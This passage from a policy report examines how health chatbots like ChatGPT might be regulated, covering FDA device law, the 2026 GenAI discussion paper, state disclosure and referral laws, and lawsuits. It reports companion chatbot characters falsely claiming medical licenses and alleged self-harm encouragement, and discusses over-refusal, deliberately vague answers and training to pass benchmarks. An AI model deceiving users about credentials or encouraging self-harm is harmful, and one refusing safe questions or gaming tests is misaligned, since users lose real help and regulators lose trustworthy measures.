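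Better evidence of intent comes from what OpenAI did build, including the physicians' rubrics that score its models on whether they urge users strongly enough to seek care. A company that trains a model to recognize when someone needs a hospital has arguably designed it for triage. OpenAI could reply, with some force, that users will raise their symptoms anyway and that preparing the model for this is ordinary safety work. If the FDA treated safety training as proof of a medical purpose, a company could improve its legal position by doing less of it.

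The regulation lets officials consider a maker's knowledge that people use its product for an unadvertised purpose, but that knowledge may not be decisive either. When a device is already lawfully on the market, the maker's knowledge that health professionals use it for something else is not enough by itself to establish a new intended use. This exception doesn't cover ChatGPT, which has no authorization and which patients mostly use by themselves, but it suggests that the FDA is wary of resting a case on knowledge alone.

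Critics are partly right that a disclaimer lets chatbot makers escape regulation. The FDA has the legal power to disregard a disclaimer, but MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the agency's purview. OpenAI's disclaimer becomes harder to reconcile with its product as the company adds features that use a person's own health records. Because ChatGPT can now use those records in any conversation, the FDA couldn't solve the problem by regulating a separate health tab.

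### Wellness apps and decision support

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on two of the exclusions. The first is for general wellness. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that software does not count as a device if its maker intends it only to encourage a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to diagnosing or treating disease. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) gives examples of qualifying claims, including help with losing weight, managing stress and improving the flow of qi. This exclusion probably covers a chatbot that plans someone's meals, but it does not cover one that discusses whether someone has a blood clot in their calf, because a clot is a disease.

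The second exclusion is for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a clinician choose a diagnosis or treatment. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the final text, gives four conditions, and the software has to meet all of them:

- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals from lab tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms or treatment guidelines.
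- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets that professional check the basis for a recommendation without relying mainly on the software.

The third condition rules out software meant for patients. The FDA's page for its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. A CITI Program training course describes such software as "generally device territory". This makes some sense, because a doctor who reads that a clot is unlikely can ask for the reasoning and check it against the patient's leg, while the patient often can't tell whether the reasoning is any good.

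The new guidance relaxes the rules for doctors' software. In 2022, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, according to the FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The agency now intends not to enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can qualify, but software that makes urgent predictions, such as of an event in the next 24 hours, is still regulated.

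The FDA counts any picture as a medical image once software analyzes it for a medical purpose, even if it was not taken for that purpose. A chatbot that examines the user's phone photo of the swollen calf therefore fails the first condition too, and would do so even if the user were a doctor.

The FDA may still choose not to act against a chatbot that falls outside the exclusions. Its 2022 policy on software and mobile apps put simple symptom checkers under enforcement discretion, including those that turn a checklist of symptoms into possible conditions and advice on when to see a clinician. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT does the same thing in conversation. The FDA could answer that a checklist, unlike a chatbot, has a fixed set of outputs that someone can review in advance. The January guidance doesn't settle this question, which probably matters more to the person in the calf example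 than the statutory exclusions do.

### The same question in the EU, the UK and Australia

Other jurisdictions also consider the maker's intent, but they judge it mainly by the maker's own materials. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation lists the label, instructions, promotional claims and clinical evaluation. Its preamble adds that general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in a healthcare setting. Ordinary ChatGPT fits that description well.

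The EU is strict about software that counts as a medical device. Under the regulation's original rule for software, a program that informs diagnostic decisions starts in class IIa, where an independent body normally has to assess it. It moves up to class III, the highest, if a decision based on its output could cause death. A chatbot sold for checking swollen legs could well be placed in class III.

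British law also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose. In a 2023 blog post on large language models, the models behind chatbots, the UK regulator, the MHRA, wrote that general-purpose models were unlikely to be medical devices if their developers made no medical claims, but that models developers adapted or directed toward medical purposes probably would be. The MHRA also rejects a statement that a product "is not a medical device" if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. That would make OpenAI's wording for ChatGPT Health harder to defend, since the regulator would read it alongside the promise to help with test results.

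Australia's Therapeutic Goods Act defines a product's purpose by the supplier's labels, instructions, advertising and technical documents. The country's regulator, the TGA, applies device rules to language models with a medical purpose, and holds a company that builds one into a medical product responsible as the manufacturer. Like the US, Australia exempts some decision support software, but only if it serves health professionals.

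On paper, the FDA has the most freedom to use a product's design and known use as evidence against its maker. OpenAI left Europe out of the January launch of ChatGPT Health, and device law may have been one reason. Europe's privacy rules are at least as likely an explanation, because OpenAI didn't exclude Australia, which has a similar device test.

### The advisers on AI therapists

The FDA has examined chatbots most closely in mental health. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on November 6, 2025, to discuss AI therapy. By then, the agency had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI.

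*FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) reports that the FDA asked an expert panel to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that imitates a therapist for adults with major depression. Some members thought it could help people who were waiting for a clinician. Others worried about wrong advice, missed emotional cues and who would own the conversations. Several wanted a clinician to review the chats and take over when needed. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist, said he would expect regular reports on any patient he prescribed it to, as he would from a human therapist.

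The FDA then dropped the prescription from the scenario, so that people with depression could use the chatbot without seeing a clinician. Goodman said this "would make me very nervous". Panel members wanted randomized trials run independently of the developer, and Ray Dorsey, who directs a brain research center, asked for years of safety data on thousands of people. When the FDA extended the scenario to children, the panel's chair, Ami Bhatt, said the members were so concerned that they didn't know what to say.

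These views would be hard to reconcile with leaving ChatGPT unregulated, because people already use it much like the over-the-counter product that worried the panel. But the panel was judging a product that claims to treat major depression. John Torous, another psychiatrist, asked what such a chatbot should be compared with, and suggested a medication, a walk or a conversation on some other topic. For many people who discuss their depression with ChatGPT at night, the realistic alternative may be no help at all, and a trial against standard therapy would not show whether ChatGPT is better than that.

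### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. Many companies had expected draft guidance instead. The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and doesn't address whether its ideas would need new legal authority. Even so, it is the most detailed account of how the FDA might test a chatbot.

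#### The risk grid, and where the calf falls

The FDA suggests placing each function of a product on a grid, with one axis for how independently the software acts and the other for how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares this with an existing medical device standard that weighs the probability of harm against its severity. In the grid, the software's independence stands in for probability, since a person has less chance to catch a mistake when the software acts alone.

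Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the four positions on the first axis. A risk score for future heart trouble is non-directive information, and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care is action-directing. The swollen calf could produce an answer in any of the four:

| Position | Possible response to the calf question |
|---|---|
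| Informational, non-directive | Long flights raise the risk of clots in the leg |
| Informational, action-directing | "Go to a clinic today" or "Monday is soon enough" |
| Action-taking, supervised by a professional | The chatbot orders a scan and a doctor approves it |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | The chatbot prescribes a blood thinner by itself |

The useful answers to the calf question are in the second row. The first row's answer could move there too, because the FDA sees directiveness as a continuum. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The agency is also considering how to assess conversations that begin with general facts and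 drift toward instructions, as happens when a chatbot asks whether the calf is warm.

"You have a muscle strain" is harder to classify. Crowell & Moring lists assigning a clinical diagnosis among the action-taking functions. The FDA may have been thinking of software that enters a diagnosis in a patient's chart, but telling a patient this outright, with no doctor involved, could arguably count as autonomous.

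On the second axis, the FDA puts hydrocortisone for poison ivy near the bottom and deciding whether to go to an emergency room with chest pain near the top. A possible clot belongs near the chest pain example, and may belong higher still because the user is a patient. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether patients face greater risk because they are less able to judge an output.

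The FDA also counts both false reassurance and false alarms as errors. Telling someone with a clot to wait delays care, while sending everyone with a sore leg to the emergency room causes anxiety, cost and, over time, a loss of trust. Lawsuits mostly punish false reassurance, so counting both would be an improvement on liability.

#### An exam for software

Traditional software testing runs a representative sample of inputs and checks the outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's concern that a chatbot's possible inputs and outputs may be too numerous for this to be practical. Medical schools have a similar problem, since no exam can cover every patient a doctor will meet. The FDA is therefore considering a "competency-based" assessment, similar to board exams followed by supervised practice.

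The exam stage is called benchmarking. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a maker would use the ones that suit its product. They include recognizing emergencies, staying within the product's scope, expressing uncertainty, asking good follow-up questions, calculating doses, and performing equally well for different groups of people. For the calf example, testers might write the same case in a hundred ways. In some, the user would mention breathlessness only in the fourth message, write in dialect, or insist that it was nothing. The testers would then count how many messages the chatbot took to urge the user to seek care, and how often it ended up agreeing with the user.

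Unlike licensing bills, this scheme also counts over-refusal as a failure. Over-refusal means declining to answer a question that the chatbot could have answered safely, or watering down the answer.

The maker would have to fix its scoring rules and pass marks in advance, and the graders, whether human or AI, would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. For the question about the calf, a nurse on a telephone advice line would be a fairer comparison than a doctor who can press on the leg.

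The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks whether good exam results carry over to real use. The FDA describes five methods, in rising order of rigor:

- running the software on past patients' information
- letting it work in a live clinic with its answers hidden from everyone treating the patient
- having trained actors consult it
- asking clinicians to judge its handling of real cases
- conducting a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial

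It doesn't expect every product to need the last of these.

Some of these methods suit ChatGPT poorly. Hiding the answers from users makes sense for a new hospital product, but hundreds of millions of people already read ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI has an enormous supply of past conversations, but it usually doesn't know the outcomes, because a user who had a clot rarely comes back to report it. Medical records could provide some of those outcomes for users who agree to connect them.

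The idea also gives software a way to qualify, which the licensing approach lacked. The FDA cites academic proposals to model regulation on medical licensure, and the Congressional Research Service mentions suggestions that generative AI is closer to a health care provider than to a device. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports some lawyers' concerns about whether the agency has authority over products that can perform a doctor's duties. States license doctors, and the FDA has traditionally stayed out of medical practice.

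#### Monitoring after release

Testing before release won't catch every problem, so the FDA describes three kinds of checks afterward. The maker could repeat the benchmark tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declines in performance as users or the underlying model change. Unlike OpenAI's own monitoring, these checks would include outsiders reviewing some of the answers.

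The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterward. Innolitics strongly favors this, arguing that a premarket study tests one frozen version months before launch and that its cost can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics would earn money from building the monitoring systems, but its point about frozen versions is sound. Lenz is more doubtful, because the FDA has said before that later data could make up for some early uncertainty and, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to act on this. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority.

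Relying on monitoring is less attractive when errors are rare and serious. A team might need to review many conversations about sore legs to find one in which the chatbot missed a blood clot, and by then the patient would already have stayed home instead of seeking care.

#### Files on the underlying models

Many health products run on another company's general-purpose model. A startup selling a leg-pain checker built on OpenAI's technology may know little about how OpenAI trained the model or when it will change. The FDA suggests that developers like OpenAI could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file with details such as the model's training data, known failures, guardrails and plans for announcing updates. With OpenAI's permission, the startup could refer to that file in its own application to the FDA without seeing it.

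The file would not authorize the model for medical use, and the startup would still have to prove that its finished product was safe. This makes sense for the leg-pain checker, but it also means that OpenAI could supply the technology for dozens of reviewed products while its own chatbot answered the same questions without review. The FDA asks what would make the files useful, given that developers have little incentive to disclose.

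#### What the FDA left open

All of this applies only to software that already counts as a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't clarify which generative AI functions are devices, even though this is the first thing many developers need to know. The FDA also doesn't connect the grid to the three existing device classes or explain how much evidence each part of it would require.

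Clear rules could take a long time. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance followed years later. Several more generations of chatbots will probably answer questions about symptoms such as a swollen calf before the rules are clear.

### What commenters told the FDA

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments with competing advice. They came from patients, providers and medical technology firms, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

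In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, mainly asks the FDA for clearer boundaries. It wants the agency to decide whether a function is a device before assessing its risk, and to publish worked examples of where functions belong on the framework's grid. The Chamber agrees that "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an answer less directive, and that unnecessary referrals cause harm, as missed ones do. It also warns that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories rather than the actual risk.

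The Chamber objects to treating software as riskier merely because patients use it. It would judge risk by how the output leads to a medical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews it first. That principle is reasonable, but it doesn't make a chatbot answering the calf question less risky, because nobody reviews the answer and the user may act on it within minutes.

In September, MedTech Dive published interviews that included calls for the FDA to regulate commercial chatbots. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, called these chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. His proposal would close the gap left by regulating products according to their intended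 use, but it would probably require an act of Congress, because the current definition of a device depends on a medical purpose.

### Models that change faster than reviews

The most practical objection is that review would be too slow. The Congressional Research Service explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Significant changes generally require another submission. AI companies may replace a model every few months and adjust its instructions far more often. A requirement to fully review each version would either leave users with outdated software or go unenforced. Delay can also hurt patients if the new version is better at spotting clots.

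Congress dealt with part of this problem in 2022, when it authorized predetermined change control plans, in which a device's maker describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA had accepted the first such plans in 2020.

These plans work best for predictable changes, such as retraining a scan reader on more scans. OpenAI can't fully describe in advance how its next model will differ from the current one, but it could commit to a test. Under the FDA's benchmark idea, a maker could run each new version through the same cases as the previous one and release it only if it did at least as well. Much of that testing could be automated, so it wouldn't have to take months. The cases would have to stay secret and change regularly, or companies would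 end up training their models to pass them.

The agency's TEMPO pilot also lets some digital health companies collect real-world data without premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. The speed at which chatbots change is therefore a good argument against reviewing every version from scratch, but a weaker one against requiring a standard test.

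A harder problem is that the FDA can mark a chatbot down for over-refusal only if it reviews the product, and a company can make review less likely by keeping the chatbot's answers vague. OpenAI, for example, might have ChatGPT only list the causes of a swollen calf. ChatGPT would then look more like a source of health information and less like a device than if it urged the user to visit a clinic that day, but it would be less useful to someone with a clot. To prevent this, the FDA would have to review general-purpose chatbots on the grounds that people use them for diagnosis, regardless of what their makers claim or how cautiously the chatbots answer.

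## The case for labels, warnings and referrals

Under both licensing law and device law, a company can reduce its legal risk by making its chatbot's health answers vaguer. A third approach lets the chatbot answer and regulates how it delivers the answer. The company has to be honest that a chatbot is answering, and the chatbot has to refer people to medical care when they describe something dangerous.

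Supporters argue that some people ask a chatbot because a doctor is slow, expensive or embarrassing to see, and that turning them away does harm. They see much of the danger in two narrower problems: some users trust an answer because they think it comes from a clinician, and some stay at home when they need urgent care. Labels address the first problem and referrals the second. Such rules also work well for new models. For example, a duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis line applies to each new version without a fresh review.

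Laws requiring labels, warnings or referrals are also easier to pass than a licensing law. The California Assembly voted 79 to 0 for a bill to stop chatbots posing as clinicians, and the state Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) lists no known opponents of the bill.

The obvious weakness of labels is that they don't change the advice. A chatbot can say that it is an AI, claim no credentials and still tell someone with a blood clot to wait until Monday to see a doctor.

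### Four separate duties

People often use "disclosure" or "disclaimer" for several different rules. Applied to the swollen calf, they would require quite different things:

| Duty | What it means for the calf answer |
|---|---|
| Saying it is an AI | "I'm an AI, not a person." |
| Not posing as a licensed clinician | The chatbot never says "As a doctor, I think this is a strain." |
| Stating the limits of the answer | "I can't rule out a clot without an examination." |
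| Referring the user on signs of danger | "Have a clinician look at your leg today." |

A chatbot can satisfy one of these duties and violate another. Character.AI, a site where people talk with invented characters, labels its chats as fiction, but Pennsylvania sued the company because a character claimed to hold a medical license.

### Saying that it is an AI

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give a "clear and conspicuous notification" that it isn't one. The operator must always tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI. By default, it must also remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for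 an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

The reasonable-person condition probably excuses ChatGPT from notifying most adults, since OpenAI presents it as an AI from the start. An older California law, from 2018, is even narrower, covering only bots that hide their identity to sell something or influence a vote. New York's S7263-A would have required a notice in every case. In *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), Gluck and Fryc compare state and federal legislation and find that notice requirements differ in timing, format and whether they cover all users or only minors.

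This duty does little for someone asking ChatGPT about their calf. They already know they are talking to software, and being reminded doesn't help them decide whether to see a doctor. The duty does more for users of companion apps, where a character may insist that it is a real person.

### Not posing as a clinician

Scott Winters cites California's *Assembly Bill No. 489*, which the governor approved in October 2025, in his suit against OpenAI. The law's two main clauses cover slightly different conduct.

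One clause of California's AB 489 extends the state's rules on professional titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system. Those rules make it a crime for an unlicensed person to use certain words or letters that imply a license. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), they explicitly covered only the misrepresentation of individuals or corporations, so it was open to dispute whether they applied to software.

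The other clause prohibits any term, letter or phrase that "indicates or implies" that the advice comes from "a natural person in possession of the appropriate license". The bill's author gave the example of a "nurse advice" chat box, where people should be able to trust that a human nurse is giving the advice. A chatbot that called itself an "AI doctor" might not violate this clause, because it wouldn't be claiming to be human, but the older title rules could still apply.

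Both clauses cover a system's "advertising or functionality", so the company is responsible for what the chatbot tells users as well as for its marketing. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so a character that introduced itself as a doctor in 10,000 conversations would commit at least 10,000 violations. The law sets no penalty amount of its own, but the licensing board for the relevant profession can ask a court for an injunction or use its other existing powers. Preparations have been modest. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists a newsletter item and a new enforcement code among the board's tasks.

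AB 489 has no exemption for general-purpose chatbots, but their ordinary answers would rarely violate it. An answer such as "This is probably a strain, so Monday is fine" doesn't present the chatbot as licensed. OpenAI's publicity about the physicians who review its sample answers comes a little closer to a violation, but it would probably still be lawful because the company doesn't suggest that one of them is writing the reply.

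Athni (2026), in a journal commentary on the Pennsylvania case, mentions a broader dispute over whether systems with no accountability and no legal duty to put patients first should fill the same role as medical professionals. AB 489 does not address that dispute, and it allows software to do a clinician's work as long as no one mistakes it for a clinician.

### Stating the limits of an answer

The third duty has the weakest legal basis. The nearest example is another California law, which applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer that it was generated by AI, along with clear instructions for reaching a human. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt, which is sensible because someone accountable has checked them. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction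 over physicians who break the rule.

OpenAI isn't a clinic, so this law doesn't govern ChatGPT's answers to the public. Clinics must tell patients who wrote a message and whom to call, but not what the message could have got wrong. SB 243 has a similarly general provision that requires operators to tell users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

Companies mostly write their own disclaimers, which are usually about the chatbot, such as "I'm not a doctor", and could be attached to any health question. A disclaimer about the specific answer would be more useful. If a user asks about leg pain, "I can't tell a strain from a clot without an examination" gives them a reason to see someone.

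A legislature would find the specific version harder to require. It could oblige chatbots to name any serious cause they can't rule out, but a headache can be a sign of a brain tumor, and a chatbot that always said so would frighten many people whose headaches are harmless. The rule would need to set how likely and how urgent a cause must be before a chatbot has to mention it, which would make it close to a rule on triage. A fixed sentence is easier to write and inspect, though that doesn't mean people will take notice of it.

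### Referring people on signs of danger

SB 243 contains the clearest referral rule. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, the chatbot must show a notification directing them to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website. The right to sue for $1,000 or more per violation applies here too.

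From July 1, 2027, operators must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports won't include how many people the chatbot failed to refer, or how many followed the advice. A company with a very sensitive detection system would report many referrals and look diligent, even if most of those users had expressed no suicidal thoughts.

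Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026) describes a January proposal in Washington to make companion chatbots refer suicidal users to a service such as the 988 crisis line. By June 2026, Washington was one of 11 states with a chatbot law, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026).

Suicide is a natural place for such rules to begin, because users often state the danger in words and one phone number suits nearly everyone. Families had also sued chatbot companies over suicides, which gave lawmakers specific cases to respond to. Physical emergencies are harder to recognize and refer. A user with a blood clot may mention a sore leg on Tuesday and breathlessness on Thursday without connecting the two, and could need either a clinic or an ambulance.

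The referral duties in SB 243 and the Washington proposal apply only to suicide or self-harm, so they wouldn't have helped Winters.

### The American Medical Association's proposals

On April 22, 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), a large physicians' group, wrote to the leaders of three congressional caucuses on AI and digital health to ask for a package that combines several of these duties. Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026) summarizes the letters.

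Chatbots would have to disclose that they are machines and whether any clinician is overseeing the conversation. No AI tool could present itself as a licensed clinician, and the Federal Trade Commission could penalize deceptive practices under its existing powers. Chatbots would also need systems to detect suicidal thoughts and risk of self-harm. These systems would direct users to suitable help and use calming language instead of drawing vulnerable people further into the conversation. Developers would have to monitor their products after release and report serious incidents.

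The AMA doesn't think labels and referrals are enough, however. It wants Congress to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions, and it wants the FDA to review any tool that does so. It thinks a company shouldn't be able to avoid that review by adding a simple disclaimer. Its reason is that a chatbot can move from casual talk to something like therapy within one session, which rules written for fixed products can't easily handle.

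That reasoning applies just as well to a conversation that starts with jet lag and ends with a swollen leg. The letters concern mental health, though, so most of the package would not cover a question about the leg. The exception is the ban on posing as a clinician, which would cover any AI tool. Emotional dependency is a good reason to treat mental health separately, but the risk of a fatal mistake is a weaker one because physical illness carries it too.

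### Characters that claimed to be doctors

States have so far enforced the second duty most visibly against role-playing sites. In Pennsylvania, a state investigator opened a free Character.AI account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the investigator told Emilie that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment.

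He then asked whether Emilie could assess if medication would help, and it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, practiced for seven years and be licensed in Pennsylvania, and it gave an invalid license number. By mid-April 2026, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

Pennsylvania sued on May 1 under its Medical Practice Act because it had no chatbot law (Spotlight PA, 2026). The act lets the medical board seek an injunction against unlicensed practice without showing that anyone was hurt, which is an advantage over a damages suit like Winters'. The Shapiro Administration also asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the conduct while the case continues, and set up a form, hotline and email address for complaints about other bots.

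Character.AI answered that its characters are fictional and that it puts "prominent disclaimers in every chat". Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, thinks this defense may be hard to sustain because Emilie's claims were so specific. Fiction deserves some leeway, since an actor who plays a surgeon isn't practicing medicine. But an actor doesn't offer to assess a member of the audience, and a disclaimer that everything is fiction is hard to reconcile with a character that gives a license number when a user asks for one.

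Character.AI could also argue that users created most of its more than 18 million characters. But Pennsylvania argues that the company practices medicine by allowing a character to present itself as a doctor, no matter who wrote the profile. If a court accepts this, the company would have to police all of its characters.

The problem extends beyond one site. In *multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, White (2026) describes how reporters at Spotlight PA gave lists of symptoms to ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania license numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini didn't claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

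The Talkie result is more troubling than the Replika one. The Replika character first said that it couldn't give advice and suggested a healthcare provider. It produced a license number only after the reporter told the character that it was a doctor, and a user who does that is unlikely to be fooled. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" was already on the site, with more than 37,000 "connectors". It suggested depression as a cause of the symptoms, claimed five years of practice and gave its license number as 12345.

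Kindroid explained that its model invents a plausible number to suit the role, as it would invent a patient's history, and can't look anything up in the state's registry. This is probably accurate, but it is also a good argument for the state, because users can't tell which details the model made up. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, doubted that the sites' disclaimers get through to users. Pennsylvania's Senate passed a bill in March requiring frequent reminders and crisis referrals, but by June a House committee still hadn't voted on it.

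Kentucky has also sued Character.AI, on different grounds. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes claims that the company misrepresented the service as safe for minors and failed to disclose that its chatbots could tell children the chatbots were real. The state wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits. In a new filing in October, its attorney general alleged that the characters sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). This is mainly a child-safety case, and the harm does not depend on characters claiming medical credentials.

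Character.AI may not be around to pay, because its parent company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with a $20 million offer from Disney for its assets, according to Law360's *Meet The Attorneys Guiding Character.AI Through Ch. 11*. Bankruptcy generally doesn't prevent a state from acting to stop unlawful conduct, so Pennsylvania can probably keep seeking its injunction. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked for privacy and safety protections in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that the company adopted its recent limits on minors voluntarily, so a buyer could reverse them.

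### Which rules reach ChatGPT

SB 243 is the difficult case. A bill analysis from the California Legislature contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini" with apps marketed as companions, which suggests that lawmakers mainly had the companion apps in mind. But the definition they adopted covers any system, however it is marketed, that has a human-like conversational interface and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions.

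ChatGPT can do that, and none of the law's three exclusions fits it well. One covers bots used only for purposes such as customer service, internal research, technical assistance or productivity. ChatGPT doesn't qualify because people also use it for other things, such as talking about a divorce. The other two cover bots confined to a video game and certain voice-controlled speakers.

The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims likewise thinks a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether the law covers it, and Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warns that the law may cover ordinary virtual assistants. The law therefore probably covers ChatGPT and requires it to have a suicide protocol in California.

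The exclusions grew as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version, summarized by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, excluded only customer-service bots. Governing reported that the bill had narrowed considerably and lost some support.

In 2026, bills in other states included a larger exemption. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a law that Oregon had just passed. The six bills had nearly the same structure as Oregon's law, but all except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. That exemption could free companies such as Google and Meta from having to identify their chatbots as AI and prevent outputs that encourage suicide. The bills also restricted lawsuits, and the strictest of these restrictions left enforcement entirely to the attorney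 general.

Exempting chatbots based on where they appear makes little sense for safety. A blood clot in the calf is equally dangerous whether someone asks about it in a standalone app or in a chat window attached to their email. The exemption would make more commercial sense for a company that can add a chatbot to its already popular services than for OpenAI, whose main product is the chatbot.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, described the familiar practice of lobbyists supplying full bill texts. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, hadn't seen any model bill and said Google had been consistent about what it wanted. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered questions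 about who wrote the exemptions. The shared wording suggests some coordination, and Google tried to influence at least one text, but this doesn't show that it drafted all six. Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska had chatbot laws by June, though not necessarily with the March wording.

States can also sue the maker of a general-purpose chatbot without any of these laws. In October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children, seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

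### The swollen calf under two rules

Suppose a state required a fixed disclaimer on every health answer. ChatGPT might then tell the person with the swollen calf:

> A sore, swollen calf after a long flight is often a muscle strain, and rest usually helps. Less commonly, it can be a blood clot. I am an AI, not a doctor, and this is not medical advice. Please consult a healthcare professional.

Every sentence in the answer is defensible, but none tells the user whether this can wait until Monday. "Please consult a healthcare professional" would be the same advice for a rash or a stiff neck, so the user can't tell from it how urgent the problem is. The answer would still comply if it didn't mention the clot.

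A rule that refers by urgency would instead specify signs and a destination for each level of danger. For leg pain, a simple version might be:

- **Ambulance now:** the user also has trouble breathing or chest pain, coughs up blood, or faints.
- **Clinician today:** one leg is swollen and painful after a long flight, without those signs.
- **Care at home:** both legs ache mildly, with no swelling, and the user knows which changes would call for help.

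The answer would then look more like this:

> Swelling and pain in one calf after a long flight can mean a blood clot, and I can't rule that out from a description. Please have a clinician examine your leg today, even if it feels like a strain. If you are short of breath, have chest pain, cough up blood or feel faint, call an ambulance now.

This version states a limit that is relevant to the decision and gives a deadline. It doesn't need to mention that the chatbot isn't a doctor. The drawback, again, is that people with strains make an unnecessary trip.

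A legislature couldn't sensibly write such a list for every symptom. It could extend SB 243's method to physical emergencies by requiring each company to maintain and publish a referral protocol. Companies could start from the written protocols that telephone advice nurses already use. The protocol would have to consider the whole conversation, and perhaps earlier ones, or it would miss the user who reports the sore leg and the breathlessness two days apart.

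SB 243's penalties would need more thought, because a company penalized only for missed referrals would have the same incentive to over-refer as one that fears lawsuits. Regulators could reduce that incentive by also counting false alarms, as the FDA's discussion paper does, and publishing both error rates.

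## The case for keeping access to medical answers open

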